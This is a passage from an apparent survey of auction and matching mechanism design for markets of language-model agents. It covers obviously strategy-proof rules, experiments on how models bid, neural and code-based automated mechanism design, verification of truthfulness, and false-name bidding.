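| Clock at 6: leave or stay | Leave: 0 | Stay and win above 6: less than 0 |
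| Sealed second-price bid: 6 or 7 | Bid 6 and lose: 0 | Bid 7, win and pay nothing: 6 |

Unlike the ascending clock auction, the sealed auction fails the test. Bidding 6 in the sealed auction is at least as good as bidding 7 whatever the rivals bid, but an agent can see this only by comparing the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) explains that an ascending auction makes this comparison unnecessary.

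*Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) adds that staying in a clock auction until the price exceeds one's value is an obviously dominant strategy, however the operator sets the prices. Sealed-bid auctions, by contrast, require bidders to disclose exactly what they would pay and to trust the operator's calculations. According to Novikov, obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are exactly those an operator can run by making a separate commitment to each agent.

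But an obviously dominant strategy is not always simple. If White could force a win at chess, the winning strategy would be obviously dominant because it would win whatever Black did. Nobody has been able to work out such a strategy. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan used this kind of example in 2023 to motivate a scale of standards of simplicity, based on how many of its own later moves an agent must plan.

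Li's standard allows an agent to rely on its whole future plan. Under "one-step simplicity", an agent can rely only on its next move. An ascending clock meets this standard because B can stay at 4, planning to leave at the next price, and be sure not to lose money. Under "strong obvious strategy-proofness", an agent can't rely on any of its later moves. The clock fails this standard because an agent that stays at 4 can't rule out that it will keep bidding up to 60. A posted price meets it because one decision settles what the agent gets and pays.

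*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models with limited lookahead. It argues that VCG fails for agents whose valuations change with the wording of their prompts, while suitable obviously strategy-proof rules remain feasible. Guo also used games from the GTBench benchmark to estimate how far four models depart from the behaviour the theory assumes, but calls the estimates illustrative because they will change as models are updated. The point about prompts is more lasting, but simple rules can't fully protect against sensitivity to wording. If rewording a prompt changes what an agent thinks a slot is worth, the agent may leave a clock auction at the wrong price even if it follows its strategy perfectly.

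### What simple rules give up

Many useful allocations have no obviously strategy-proof implementation. Novikov lists two from matching markets: top trading cycles with three or more participants, who swap their claims on places, and stable matching in general, where no two participants would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. In auctions, Li showed that under fairly general conditions only "personal-clock" rules are obviously strategy-proof. Under these rules, an agent faces a price that moves steadily against it, or a close variant of this.

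Suppose that in the slot market B values the morning at 9 and C values the afternoon at 3, while A still values the pair at 10. Serving B and C is worth 12. The operator runs a clock for each agent and raises A's price by 2 whenever it raises B's and C's by 1. C leaves when its price passes 3. B now has to outbid A alone and leaves at 9, so A wins and welfare is 10. VCG would have served B and C, charging B 7 and C 1, but in the clock auction C left before the operator knew how much B could contribute.

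This kind of loss can grow with the number of bidders. A clock auction that uses no randomness or prior information about values can guarantee, at best, an approximation ratio of order $\log n$ across such markets with $n$ bidders, even with unlimited computing time. George Christodoulou, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Daniel Schoepflin designed an auction in 2022 that achieves this order. For 1,000 bidders, the ratio is about 7, using the natural logarithm and ignoring constants. Every obviously strategy-proof rule is also dominant-strategy truthful, so lower bounds for dominant-strategy truthful rules apply to it too.

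A clock auction also requires more messages. With prices from 0 to 49 in steps of 0.50, an agent may have to answer almost 100 questions instead of submitting one bid. That is manageable for a single item, but it adds delay and computation if each answer requires a separate call to a language model.

### How language models bid

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether a clock auction helps language models. In each auction, three copies of one model received random values from \$0 to \$49. The sealed-bid baseline had 150 bids per model. The clock auction used the same allocation and payment rule as the baseline and didn't tell bidders when others left.

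| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −\$0.50 | −\$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −\$1.60 | −\$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −\$3.30 | −\$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −\$5.30 | −\$0.30 |

The clock helped every model, and the one that had bid worst improved the most. Average errors can be misleading because bids that are too high cancel out bids that are too low, but the large errors mostly disappeared as well.

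Small errors cost an owner little in this auction. An agent that always bids \$3.30 too low misses a worthwhile purchase only when the highest rival bid falls between its bid and the item's true value to the owner. If its two rivals bid honestly, it loses about \$0.10 per auction out of an expected gain of about \$4.08. But the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so an occasional mistake of \$10 or \$20 matters much more.

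The models' stated plans suggest why they bid too low. The most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o described this kind of plan about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. It seems to have applied a habit without working out whether it suited the payment rule.

An operator can get some of the clock's benefit by explaining the rules better. Zhu and colleagues added a few sentences describing what happens if a bid wins or loses, and noting that the bid determines whether the agent wins but not the price. The average size of the error fell from \$3.20 to \$1.29, though this improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for all 20 prompts tested. Asking models to think about their opponents' likely bids raised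 the error from \$3.16 to \$3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it from \$3.20 to \$4.71. The models' explanations didn't improve with their bids, so an operator should judge agents by their bids, not by how well they describe the rules.

Part of the clock's advantage may not come from obvious strategy-proofness. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses an experiment in which people submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock determine the outcome. This "passive clock" is strategically equivalent to a sealed auction, yet it removed about half of the difference in errors between the sealed auction and a real clock. The suggested reason is that a clock leads bidders to compare each price with the next. The evidence that such presentation helps language models is mixed. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings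 of Human Bidders*, found that describing a sealed bid as an exit price on a clock helped GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Shah and colleagues also tested a newer reasoning model, GPT-5-mini. They measured errors in sealed second-price auctions as a percentage of the average honest bid.

| Bidder | Average error | Bids |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 90 |
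| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 270 |
| People (reconstructed from published results) | 5.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 87 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% | 87 |

GPT-5-mini made almost no errors that a clock auction could correct. It also never completed a clock auction. It stated the optimal strategy instead of answering price by price, so the researchers recorded no bids from it. An operator could accept such a statement as an instruction to leave at a certain price, but that would turn the clock auction back into a sealed one.

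Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models from the same company in an auction. Llama 4 Scout always bid its exact value, while the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B rarely did. As the strongest bidder, with a value of 90 against the next highest of 65, Llama 3.1 8B bid anywhere from 75 to 100. All of these bids won at the same price, so the inaccuracy cost its owner nothing, and an operator that checked only who won would have missed the difference between the models. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that replacing the model behind an agent can change how the agent responds to a market's incentives without anyone noticing.

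### Honest rankings in matching markets

Hoshino and colleagues tested newer models on harder rules. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, rule, scenario and set of preferences, with five applicants ranking five places in each trial. Besides the Boston rule, they used random serial dictatorship, in which applicants take turns in random order and each gets their best remaining choice, and deferred acceptance, in which places hold applicants provisionally and can replace them with higher-priority ones. They also used top trading cycles and an "efficiency-adjusted" version of deferred acceptance, the complicated rule under which lies often backfired.

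| Rule | Honesty always optimal for applicants? | Honest rankings, language models | Honest rankings, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |

The figures for the two kinds of deferred acceptance cover only the preferences under which a participant could gain by lying in the adjusted version. The human figures come from other experiments, some with different instructions, so small differences from them mean little.

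Because agents submitted complete rankings, none of these rules was obviously strategy-proof in the form tested. Near-perfect honesty is therefore possible without that property when a rule is easy to follow. Gemini's lower honesty rate under top trading cycles may be due to the procedure's complexity. Agents also lied more often when the prompt described a job market than when it described school admissions. GPT-5.2 ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so its results probably understate what it can do.

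Zhu and colleagues tested an obviously strategy-proof matching rule, which is possible when the schools' priorities have a suitable structure. The operator asks students in turn whether a particular school is their favourite among those left. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o made no errors in 179 and 188 answers, and Gemma made 3 in 210, but Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 in 194, or 8.2%. When submitting a full ranking, Claude put 5.8% of the pairs of schools in the wrong order. The two rates measure different things, so the experiment doesn't show that step-by-step questions helped. Two sentences explaining that a rejection doesn't hurt a student's chances elsewhere cut the average error in full rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%.

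### Whether better agents still need simple rules

Capable agents weaken the case for simplicity in familiar auctions. GPT-5-mini bids almost perfectly in a sealed second-price auction. In a further test by Zhu and colleagues, 45% of the plans from newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5, gave a reason why honest bidding was safe, compared with 2.7% for the older models. The models released in late 2026 are even stronger. If every bidder is this competent, a clock auction adds messages and restricts the possible allocations without making bids more honest.

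But the second-price auction is one of the most thoroughly explained mechanisms in these models' training text. Hoshino and colleagues saw agents name mechanisms and dominant strategies that the prompts hadn't mentioned. Agents may therefore be recalling a known answer, so their success is weaker evidence of how they would bid in an auction with unusual rules for hundreds of items. Owners with small, cheap models stand to gain most from simple formats. Simple rules also make an agent's decisions easier for its owner to check, however capable the agent is.

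The two answers are compatible if we distinguish truthfulness from simplicity. Better agents need less help recognising an honest strategy, but they are also better at exploiting rules that reward lying. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that agent markets may need stricter guarantees of strategy-proofness than human ones. Obvious strategy-proofness is worth having when it requires little sacrifice, as with a single item or a posted price. For bundles, a truthful sealed-bid mechanism with a clear explanation seems better if trials show that agents bid honestly in it.

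### Choosing between hardness and simplicity

If a truthful rule achieves acceptable welfare, the operator has little reason to rely on profitable lies being hard to find. It can then choose between a sealed format and a simpler one by weighing the welfare lost to simplicity against the errors agents make without it. The operator should consider an untruthful rule only when every workable truthful rule loses too much welfare. Preferably, the untruthful rule would give agents a legitimate way to improve the allocation, as the second-chance mechanism does.

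An operator that relies on profitable misreports being hard to find can test that assumption on completed sales. It treats the reports as true, reruns the sale with a few hundred random changes to one agent's report, and counts how many would have raised that agent's gain. If many would have, profitable misreports are easy to find, whether or not any agent has used one yet. Another warning sign is that owners with similar needs earn more when they use stronger models.

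The operator of a truthful market should look for bids that stay at a fixed fraction of the values owners later disclose, since this pattern suggests that agents are bidding as if they had to pay what they bid. If bids change suddenly after a vendor updates its model, but owners' needs have not changed, this suggests that honest bidding depended on the old model.

The prices at which agents drop out can show that a clock auction is too simple. In the example with the altered values, C left at 3 and B at 9, so together they would have paid 12 for slots that went to A for about 9. A's value might still have been higher than 12, so one such sale doesn't prove that the format is too simple. If such sales happen often, the operator should test a format that lets agents win together even when neither could win alone.

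## Using computers to design the rules

People worked out the rules described so far, mostly by proving theorems about whole classes of markets. An operator that knows what its bidders are likely to want can instead have a computer search for rules that suit them. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed this in 2002 and called it automated mechanism design. Sandholm points out in *Automated Mechanism Design* that the classic revenue-maximising auctions cover only a single item or identical units. Even when a theorem rules out a good mechanism for a whole class of markets, one may still exist for a particular market in that class.

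### The design problem as a linear program

The operator first lists the valuations that each owner might have and how likely each one is. A profile is one combination of valuations, with one for each owner. For a single good, the computer chooses two numbers for each bidder $i$ at each profile $v$: the probability $x_i(v)$ that the bidder gets the good and its payment $p_i(v)$. To maximise revenue, it makes the average of $\sum_i p_i(v)$ as large as possible subject to

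$$v_i\, x_i(v) - p_i(v) \;\ge\; v_i\, x_i(v_i', v_{-i}) - p_i(v_i', v_{-i}),$$

$$v_i\, x_i(v) - p_i(v) \;\ge\; 0, \qquad \sum_i x_i(v) \le 1.$$

The constraint in the top line must hold for every lie $v_i'$ and all reports $v_{-i}$ by the others, which makes honesty a dominant strategy. The constraints in the bottom line ensure that honest bidders never lose by taking part and that the operator doesn't sell the good twice. Every expression is linear, so a linear-programming solver can find the best rules.

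The smallest useful case has two bidders, each of whom values the good at 1 or 2 with equal probability. There are four profiles, so the program has 16 variables. A second-price auction earns 2 if both bidders value the good at 2, and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.25. The best rules earn an average of 1.50, for example by setting a minimum price of 2, which sells the good three times in four.

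No truthful rules can earn more. Fix the rival's report, and suppose a bidder wins with probability $a$ and pays $p_1$ if it reports 1, or wins with probability $b$ and pays $p_2$ if it reports 2. Willingness to take part at a value of 1 and honesty at a value of 2 require

$$p_1 \le a, \qquad p_2 \le 2b - 2a + p_1,$$

so the bidder's average payment is

$$\tfrac12 p_1 + \tfrac12 p_2 \;\le\; b - a + p_1 \;\le\; b.$$

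The chance $a$ cancels out. Selling to a bidder with a value of 1 adds nothing to revenue on average, because the operator must then charge the same bidder less when its value is 2. Selling to a bidder with a value of 2 adds at most 2. At least one bidder has that value with probability 3/4, so average revenue can't exceed 2 × 3/4 = 1.50.

Economists call these contributions, here 0 and 2, virtual values. For values that vary continuously with distribution $F$ and density $f$, the virtual value is $v - (1-F(v))/f(v)$ (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026, *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*). If values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, this equals $2v - 1$, which is negative when $v$ is below 1/2. That is why the profit-seeking seller described earlier set a minimum price of 1/2.

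The small case has another solution that also earns 1.50 but always sells the good. If both bidders report the same value, a coin toss picks the winner, who pays that value. If only one reports 2, it wins and pays 1.50. Average welfare is 1.75, compared with 1.50 under the minimum price. A solver set only to maximise revenue may return either solution, so an operator that also cares about owners should ask for the revenue-maximising solution with the highest welfare.

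A computer may also find rules that people would never propose. In Sandholm's example, a divorcing couple own a painting. Each spouse cares strongly about it with probability 0.2 and mildly otherwise. The arbitrator can't use payments or lotteries. If honesty must be a dominant strategy, the best rule always gives the painting to the same spouse, and average welfare is 21.6. If honesty only has to be best on average against an honest spouse, the best rule raises average welfare to about 32.5. Under this second rule, the arbitrator gives the painting to a spouse who alone claims to care strongly, has the couple share it if neither does, and burns it if both do, even if both are honest. The threat of burning keeps a spouse who cares only mildly from exaggerating.

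### Why the program becomes too large

With ten bidders and ten possible valuations each, there are 10 billion valuation profiles. Each profile requires a probability and a payment for every bidder, which makes 200 billion variables in total. The strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming that OpenAI released in November 2026 doesn't solve this problem, because its running time still depends on the number of variables and constraints.

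The number of profiles grows even faster with several goods. If each of $n$ bidders can have any of $k$ values for each of $m$ goods, there are $k^{nm}$ profiles. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) solved the program for two bidders and two goods with ten values per good, which gives 10,000 profiles. With twelve values per good, the program had 20,736 profiles and about 6 million constraints on honesty and participation, and it became intractable.

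How hard it is to compute the best rules also depends on whether they may use lotteries. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that for a fixed number of agents, linear programming finds the best randomised mechanism in time polynomial in the numbers of valuations and outcomes. Finding the best deterministic mechanism is NP-complete even with one agent, except when VCG already solves the problem. A deterministic rule must set every probability to 0 or 1, so the solver can't improve it gradually and may have to search through combinations of these values.

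Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, identify an exception in which an algorithm can quickly find the best deterministic truthful rule. All agents must rank the outcomes alike, and the pattern of possible imitations must be transitive. For example, every agent might want the highest credit limit a market offers, but agents with a poor payment record can't imitate those with a good one.

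An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of valuations can still be too slow when several goods are for sale. If one buyer faces 30 goods, each independently worth one of two amounts, ninety numbers describe the market completely, but the buyer has more than a billion possible valuations. Constantinos Daskalakis, Alan Deckelbaum and Christos Tzamos proved that, even if the buyer simply adds up the values of the goods, finding and running a revenue-maximising mechanism is in general as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem, which researchers believe to be much harder than finding one. Finding a mechanism that approximately maximises revenue may still be easy.

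Even with two goods, the best rule can be unexpected. Suppose one buyer's values for the goods are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Selling each good at 1/2 earns 0.500 on average, while selling them only as a pair, at the best price of about 0.816, earns 0.544. The best rule earns 0.549 by offering either good for 2/3 or both for about 0.862. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that with more goods or less regular values, the best rule may need a long list of offers or carefully chosen lotteries.

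### RegretNet and the search for profitable lies

A neural network can represent a rule without storing separate numbers for every profile. RegretNet, which Paul Dütting, Zhe Feng and colleagues introduced in 2019, was the first influential system of this kind. Training repeats these steps:

1. The computer draws a batch of valuation profiles from the distribution that the designer assumes.
2. An allocation network outputs each bidder's chance of getting each good. Its last layer keeps the total for any good from exceeding 1.
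3. A payment network charges each bidder a fraction of its reported value for what it gets, so an honest bidder never loses.
4. An inner search tries lies for each bidder and adjusts them step by step in whichever direction increases the bidder's gain.
5. The computer adjusts both networks to reduce the loss

$$-\text{revenue} \;+\; \sum_i \lambda_i r_i \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i r_i^2 .$$

Here $r_i$ is bidder $i$'s average regret against the lies the inner search found. The weight $\lambda_i$ rises as long as regret remains, so lying gradually becomes less profitable.

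The resulting auction is only approximately truthful, and for years nobody knew how much this inflated its revenue. Jiang and colleagues found out by computing a ceiling on the revenue of any dominant-strategy truthful auction. The proof for the small case combined one honesty constraint and one participation constraint, weighted so that the payments cancelled out. Jiang and colleagues train a network to choose such weights for a much larger set of constraints. The network's structure guarantees that the payments cancel, so badly chosen weights make the ceiling too high but still valid. For evenly spread values, they also proved that a ceiling computed on a grid holds for the values in between.

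The table shows average revenue for two goods when bidders' values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. GemNet, a later system, is exactly truthful.

| Bidders | RegretNet | GemNet | Ceiling for truthful auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.908 | 0.876 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 1.111 | 1.079 | 1.120 |

With two bidders, RegretNet's revenue is 0.016 above the maximum for any truthful auction, though its measured regret is only 0.001. Small violations of truthfulness can raise revenue this much because, as in two-party trade, the gain a buyer needs in order to bid honestly builds up in small steps from the lowest value to the highest. If the auction gives buyers slightly too little at each step, the operator can overcharge the highest-value buyer by the sum of the shortfalls.

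### Menus that are truthful by construction

The prices for two goods in the example above form a menu. Any menu is truthful if an agent's report can't change it and the mechanism gives each agent the best option for it according to its report. A network can then adjust the options and prices to raise revenue without ever making a lie profitable. RochetNet, from the same researchers as RegretNet, learned menus for one buyer in this way.

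With several bidders, each bidder's menu can depend on the others' bids but not on its own. Two bidders may therefore choose the same good. Cancelling one of the sales would break truthfulness, because a bidder could then influence its own options through what its rivals choose. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) penalises such conflicts during training and removes the remaining ones afterwards by changing prices. For a grid of possible bids, an optimisation program finds small price changes so that no two bidders choose the same good. Conflicts can always be removed, because in the worst case the program can make everything too expensive to buy. The program also leaves a safety margin at each grid point, based on how quickly the network's menus can change as bids change, to prevent conflicts between grid points.

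GemNet has handled up to eight bidders and ten goods. In every test, it earned more than networks restricted to weighted versions of VCG. Those networks are truthful by construction but can't represent every truthful rule. Judging by the ceilings, GemNet comes within 1.8% of the best possible revenue for two bidders and two goods, and within 3.7% for three bidders. However, it only works for bidders who add up the values of their goods or who want only one, so it can't represent A in the slot market, who needs both slots.

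*BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) allows any valuation over bundles but only one buyer. Each menu option offers a lottery over bundles at a set price. With 150 goods there are about $10^{45}$ bundles, so a menu can't list a probability for each. BundleFlow therefore learns a transformation that turns numerical vectors into bundles, and each option needs only a price and a few starting vectors with probabilities attached. In sales of 50 to 150 goods, the learned menus earned between 1.11 and 2.23 times as much as simpler ones. When each option could contain only one definite bundle instead of a lottery, revenue fell by as much as 52.7%, to about the level of the simpler menus.

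### How much data a design needs

Researchers usually train these networks on artificial valuations, which a computer can generate without limit. An operator has only its own records. Suppose it compares $K$ candidate rules on $N$ past profiles, and each rule earns between 0 and 1 per sale. A standard bound guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that every rule's average on the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of its true average if

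$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\ln (2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The rule with the best record is then at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best candidate. For 100 possible minimum prices, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the operator needs about 41,000 profiles. With a million candidates, the operator needs about 88,000. But a network with 10,000 parameters of 32 bits each can represent so many rules that the bound requires 1.1 billion profiles. Networks often need far less data than such bounds require, but an operator with a few thousand past sales has good reason to choose among a short list of simple rules.

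Knowing the market's structure reduces the number of profiles needed. For one good and $n$ bidders with independent values between 0 and 1, Chenghao Guo, Zhiyi Huang and Xinzhi Zhang proved in 2019 that about $n/\varepsilon^2$ profiles are necessary and sufficient, ignoring logarithmic factors. In 2018, Yannai Gonczarowski and Matthew Weinberg showed that a polynomial number is enough for several goods if all the values are independent and the rules only have to be approximately truthful on average. Their result doesn't provide a fast way to compute the rules. If one buyer's values for different goods are correlated, the number of profiles needed can grow exponentially with the number of goods.

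The records must also contain bidders' values, not just their bids, because an operator that trained on bids shaded below those values as if they were honest would set its prices too low. Guo and colleagues built three test distributions from real markets: eBay, auctions for the right to build Ethereum blocks, and an electricity market in which producers bid strategically.

### Bidders who differ from the data or shape it

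A rule can quickly lose its advantage if the bidders change. The table shows what the three rules for the small case earn when the chance that a bidder values the good at 2 differs from the 1/2 the designer assumed.

| Rule | Chance of 1/4 | Chance of 1/2 | Chance of 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 1.06 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| Minimum price of 2 | 0.88 | 1.50 | 1.88 |
| Always sell, charging 1.50 if only one bidder reports 2 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.75 |

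Both designed rules are optimal if the assumption is right. If high values are rarer than expected, the rule with a minimum price earns less than an ordinary second-price auction, while the rule that always sells remains the best possible. An operator unsure of its data could therefore choose the rule that does best in the worst plausible case. Novikov describes a long Russian tradition of designing rules this way, using a set of possible circumstances instead of a probability distribution.

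All three rules stay truthful when the probabilities change, because the honesty constraints don't depend on them. The same is true of menus. RegretNet has no such guarantee, because its training penalises regret only on the profiles it samples. A new kind of owner could have valuations that the training rarely covered and gain a lot by lying.

Bidders can also influence the data on purpose. Suppose the operator offers an item at 2 every day but lowers the price to 1 after a week of refusals. An owner who values the item at 2 gains nothing by accepting the higher price, so its agent should wait a week and then gain 1 a day. The series of sales rewards dishonesty even though each sale on its own is truthful. Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed proved in 2013 that a seller can learn a good price from a single repeat buyer if the buyer discounts future gains enough. If the buyer is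 perfectly patient, every pricing algorithm loses a fixed share of revenue in the worst case, however long the sales continue. An agent that trades hundreds of times a day will be close to perfectly patient.

With many owners, the operator can set each one's price using only data from the others. This removes the incentive to shade bids as long as no owner benefits from lowering other owners' prices. The operator also needs enough unrelated owners that no single one has much influence.

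### Rules written as code

An agent's owner cannot learn from a neural network's parameters why the agent lost. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, search for short programs instead. They ask a language model to write the function that picks the winner. Hand-written code then repairs the function so that it is monotone, meaning that a winner who raises its bid still wins, and adds threshold payments. A simulation measures the repaired rule's revenue, and the model receives the best programs as examples for its next attempt. Because any revenue lost in this repair lowers a program's score, the search favours programs that need little repair.

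The method rediscovered virtual values, auctions with a minimum price, and a known scheme for returning VCG revenue to bidders. This is weak evidence that it can produce new designs, since all three were probably in the model's training data. Liu and colleagues also gave the model examples of RegretNet's inputs and outputs so that it could infer a readable program that behaves like RegretNet.

*Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) applies the idea to hospital policies. Each candidate is a program that may adjust only a fixed set of administrative levers. A simulation of strategic healthcare providers scores each program, subject to limits on safety, access and distortion. The scores are reliable only to the extent that the simulated providers behave like real ones. The repair step of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, makes honesty optimal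 whatever the bidders are like.

### Checking a learned rule

A search can find only the lies it tries, so measured regret is a lower bound on what an agent could gain by lying. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this explicitly in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, though designers often report low measured regret as evidence that a rule is truthful. Their own search uses three rounds of 20 random starting reports and improves each one over 200 small steps. If only a thousandth of the possible reports gave a large gain, and the agent's gain were flat everywhere else, nothing would guide the search towards those reports, and the 60 starting points would miss them 94% of the time. Average regret can also hide the fact that an owner with an unusual valuation may gain much more from lying than the typical owner.

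Exact verification covers every possible report, including those that never appeared in training. Guo and colleagues do this for auctions of one good, where a deterministic rule with threshold payments is truthful if it is monotone. Each unit in their network is either off or linear, so they can describe the whole network with linear equations and one yes-or-no variable per unit. A solver then looks for the largest increase in a bid that turns a winner into a loser. If none exists, the rule is truthful. Otherwise, the solver returns an example, and further training penalises it.

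When training can't remove every violation of truthfulness, the operator can repair the rule during the sale. The operator computes the highest bid at which the provisional winner would lose and sets that as the winner's minimum bid. If the winner bid less, the good stays unsold. The repair always restores truthfulness but may reduce revenue.

Guo and colleagues tested this method on bidders with correlated values, for whom Myerson's theory gives no general solution. With three or more such bidders, even approximating the best deterministic auction is NP-hard. The table shows the average gap between the method's revenue and an upper bound on the revenue of any truthful auction.

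| Bidders | Verified network | RegretNet, made exactly truthful | Second-price auction with the best minimum price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

With five bidders, a truthful version of RegretNet earns less than an auction that can be described in one sentence. This suggests that some of the original system's apparent advantage came from violations of truthfulness.

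Exact verification works only for small networks, because the number of on-off combinations can double with every added unit. Solvers also round their numbers, so they can miss tiny violations. A machine-checked proof avoids both problems by establishing truthfulness from the rule's structure. In 2016 Gilles Barthe and colleagues used a computer to check proofs of the incentive properties of VCG and of a method by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian. That method makes an existing algorithm truthful by matching valuations, and its proof covers every algorithm the operator might use.

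A similar proof could show that menus are truthful. The argument is short and doesn't depend on a network's parameters, so a computer would need to check it only once. The operator would still have to verify that the menus never sell the same good twice, which does depend on the parameters. In RegretNet, by contrast, the network's structure prevents overselling, but truthfulness depends on training.

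A proof holds only under its assumptions, and a deployed market may violate them if, for example, the theorem assumes that owners have no budget limits or that bidders act alone. The code that runs must also match the rule in the proof. To ensure this for a combinatorial VCG auction, Marco Caminati, Manfred Kerber, Christoph Lange and Colin Rowat generated the program directly from a machine-checked specification in 2015. Even then, the operator needs trials to find out whether real agents recognise that honest bidding is best for them.

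### What readable rules cost

Kong and colleagues try to make an existing network understandable instead of replacing it. They split its internal activity into 512 features and had a language model describe when each is active. In 165 cases, strengthening the feature consistently shifted an outcome, such as revenue or a bidder's share, in the expected direction. Some of these changes also made lying more or less profitable, so the method can help engineers find weak points. But the descriptions are too unreliable to settle a dispute. A second model used them to predict whether a feature would be active, in a test where the feature was active half the time, and 63% of its "active" predictions were right.

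An owner who wants to contest a result must be able to recompute it. Under VCG, anyone with the bids and enough computing power can do so. With a learned menu, an owner can confirm that its agent got the best option on offer, but not that the prices were reasonable. Showing the menu may also reveal something about rivals' bids. If the rules are written as a short program, an owner can read them and test them on hypothetical bids.

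Redesigning the rules often adds only modest revenue. For two bidders and two goods with evenly spread values, separate second-price auctions with a minimum price of 1/2 earn 0.833. GemNet earns 5% more, and the ceiling for any truthful auction is 7% more. With three bidders, the separate auctions earn 1.063, and GemNet's advantage shrinks to under 2%. Attracting a third bidder to the simple auctions raises revenue by more than 27%, far more than redesigning the rules for two bidders can. Guo and colleagues likewise found that a second-price auction loses less of the possible revenue with five bidders than with two.

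An operator with several competing bidders should therefore start with a readable rule and, if possible, compute an upper bound on revenue before considering a neural network. If the rule's revenue falls far below that bound, the operator can study a learned rule for ideas, look for a short program that captures most of the gain, and verify that program. If the goal is welfare and the operator can compute the best allocation, it can use VCG, which is already optimal.

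The case for learning is strongest when a single buyer is choosing among many related goods. In that setting, BundleFlow's menus earned 11% to 123% more than simpler ones. Openness is also easier because there are no rival bids to take into account, so the operator can publish the menu in advance as a fixed price list. However, a long list of lotteries over bundles would still be hard for an owner to read without an agent's help.

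## Resisting false identities, collusion and a dishonest operator

Proofs that a mechanism is truthful usually cover one agent lying under one name, in a sale whose operator follows the rules. In a real market, an owner can enter bids under several names, rival owners can agree on what to bid, and the operator can cheat.

### One owner, several names

Suppose only two agents want the slots. A's owner values the pair at 10, and D's owner, who also needs both slots, values it at 8. Under VCG with honest bids, A wins and pays 8. D can do better by entering two identities, one bidding 10 for the morning and the other 10 for the afternoon. Their total of 20 beats A's 10. Each identity pays the loss it causes the other bidders, which is zero. Without the morning identity, the others' best total would be 10, and with it they still get 10 from the afternoon identity's bid. D therefore gets both slots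 for nothing, while revenue falls from 8 to 0 and welfare from 10 to 8.

If D valued the pair at only 1, the same bids would win and welfare would fall from 10 to 1. But bidding under false identities is risky when honest agents want single slots. With B and C bidding their usual 6 and 7, D's identities would pay 13 in total for a pair worth 8.

An agent that would win anyway can use false names to pay less. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) describe a bidder that values each of two goods at 7 and faces a rival that values the pair at 12. Under one name the bidder wins both goods and pays 12, but under two names it pays 5 for each, or 10 in total.

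Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that a false identity can also win and then vanish. Suppose A bids 10 for the pair, and another owner values the afternoon at 2. That owner's agent bids 2 for the afternoon under its own name and 20 for the morning under a false one. Both bids win. The real identity owes nothing, and the false one owes 8 but disappears without paying. The operator can prevent this by requiring a deposit that covers each bid.

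False names can sometimes increase the total gain from trade. In the earlier example of McAfee's exchange, the operator excluded a buyer with a value of 6. If that buyer also bids 4 under a second name, the midpoint of the fourth pair rises to 5.50. All three worthwhile trades then go through at that price, and total gain rises from 12 to 13.

### What false-name-proof rules give up

A mechanism is false-name-proof if bidding honestly under one name is a dominant strategy, even for an agent that could use several. Yokoo and his co-authors proved that no false-name-proof auction for bundles always finds the best allocation.

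Suppose A bids 10 for a pair of slots, while B and C each want one of them and value it at 8. An efficient rule gives the slots to B and C. It can't charge B more than about 2, because B could bid just over 2 and still win, and no honest winner may pay more than its bid. The same limit applies to C. Now suppose that one agent that values each slot at 8 replaces B and C. The rule can't charge this agent more than about 4 for both slots, or the agent would bid under two names instead. But then an agent that values each slot at only 4 could claim to value each at 8, and get slots worth 8 to it for about 4. If it had bid honestly, the slots would have gone to A, so it gains by lying.

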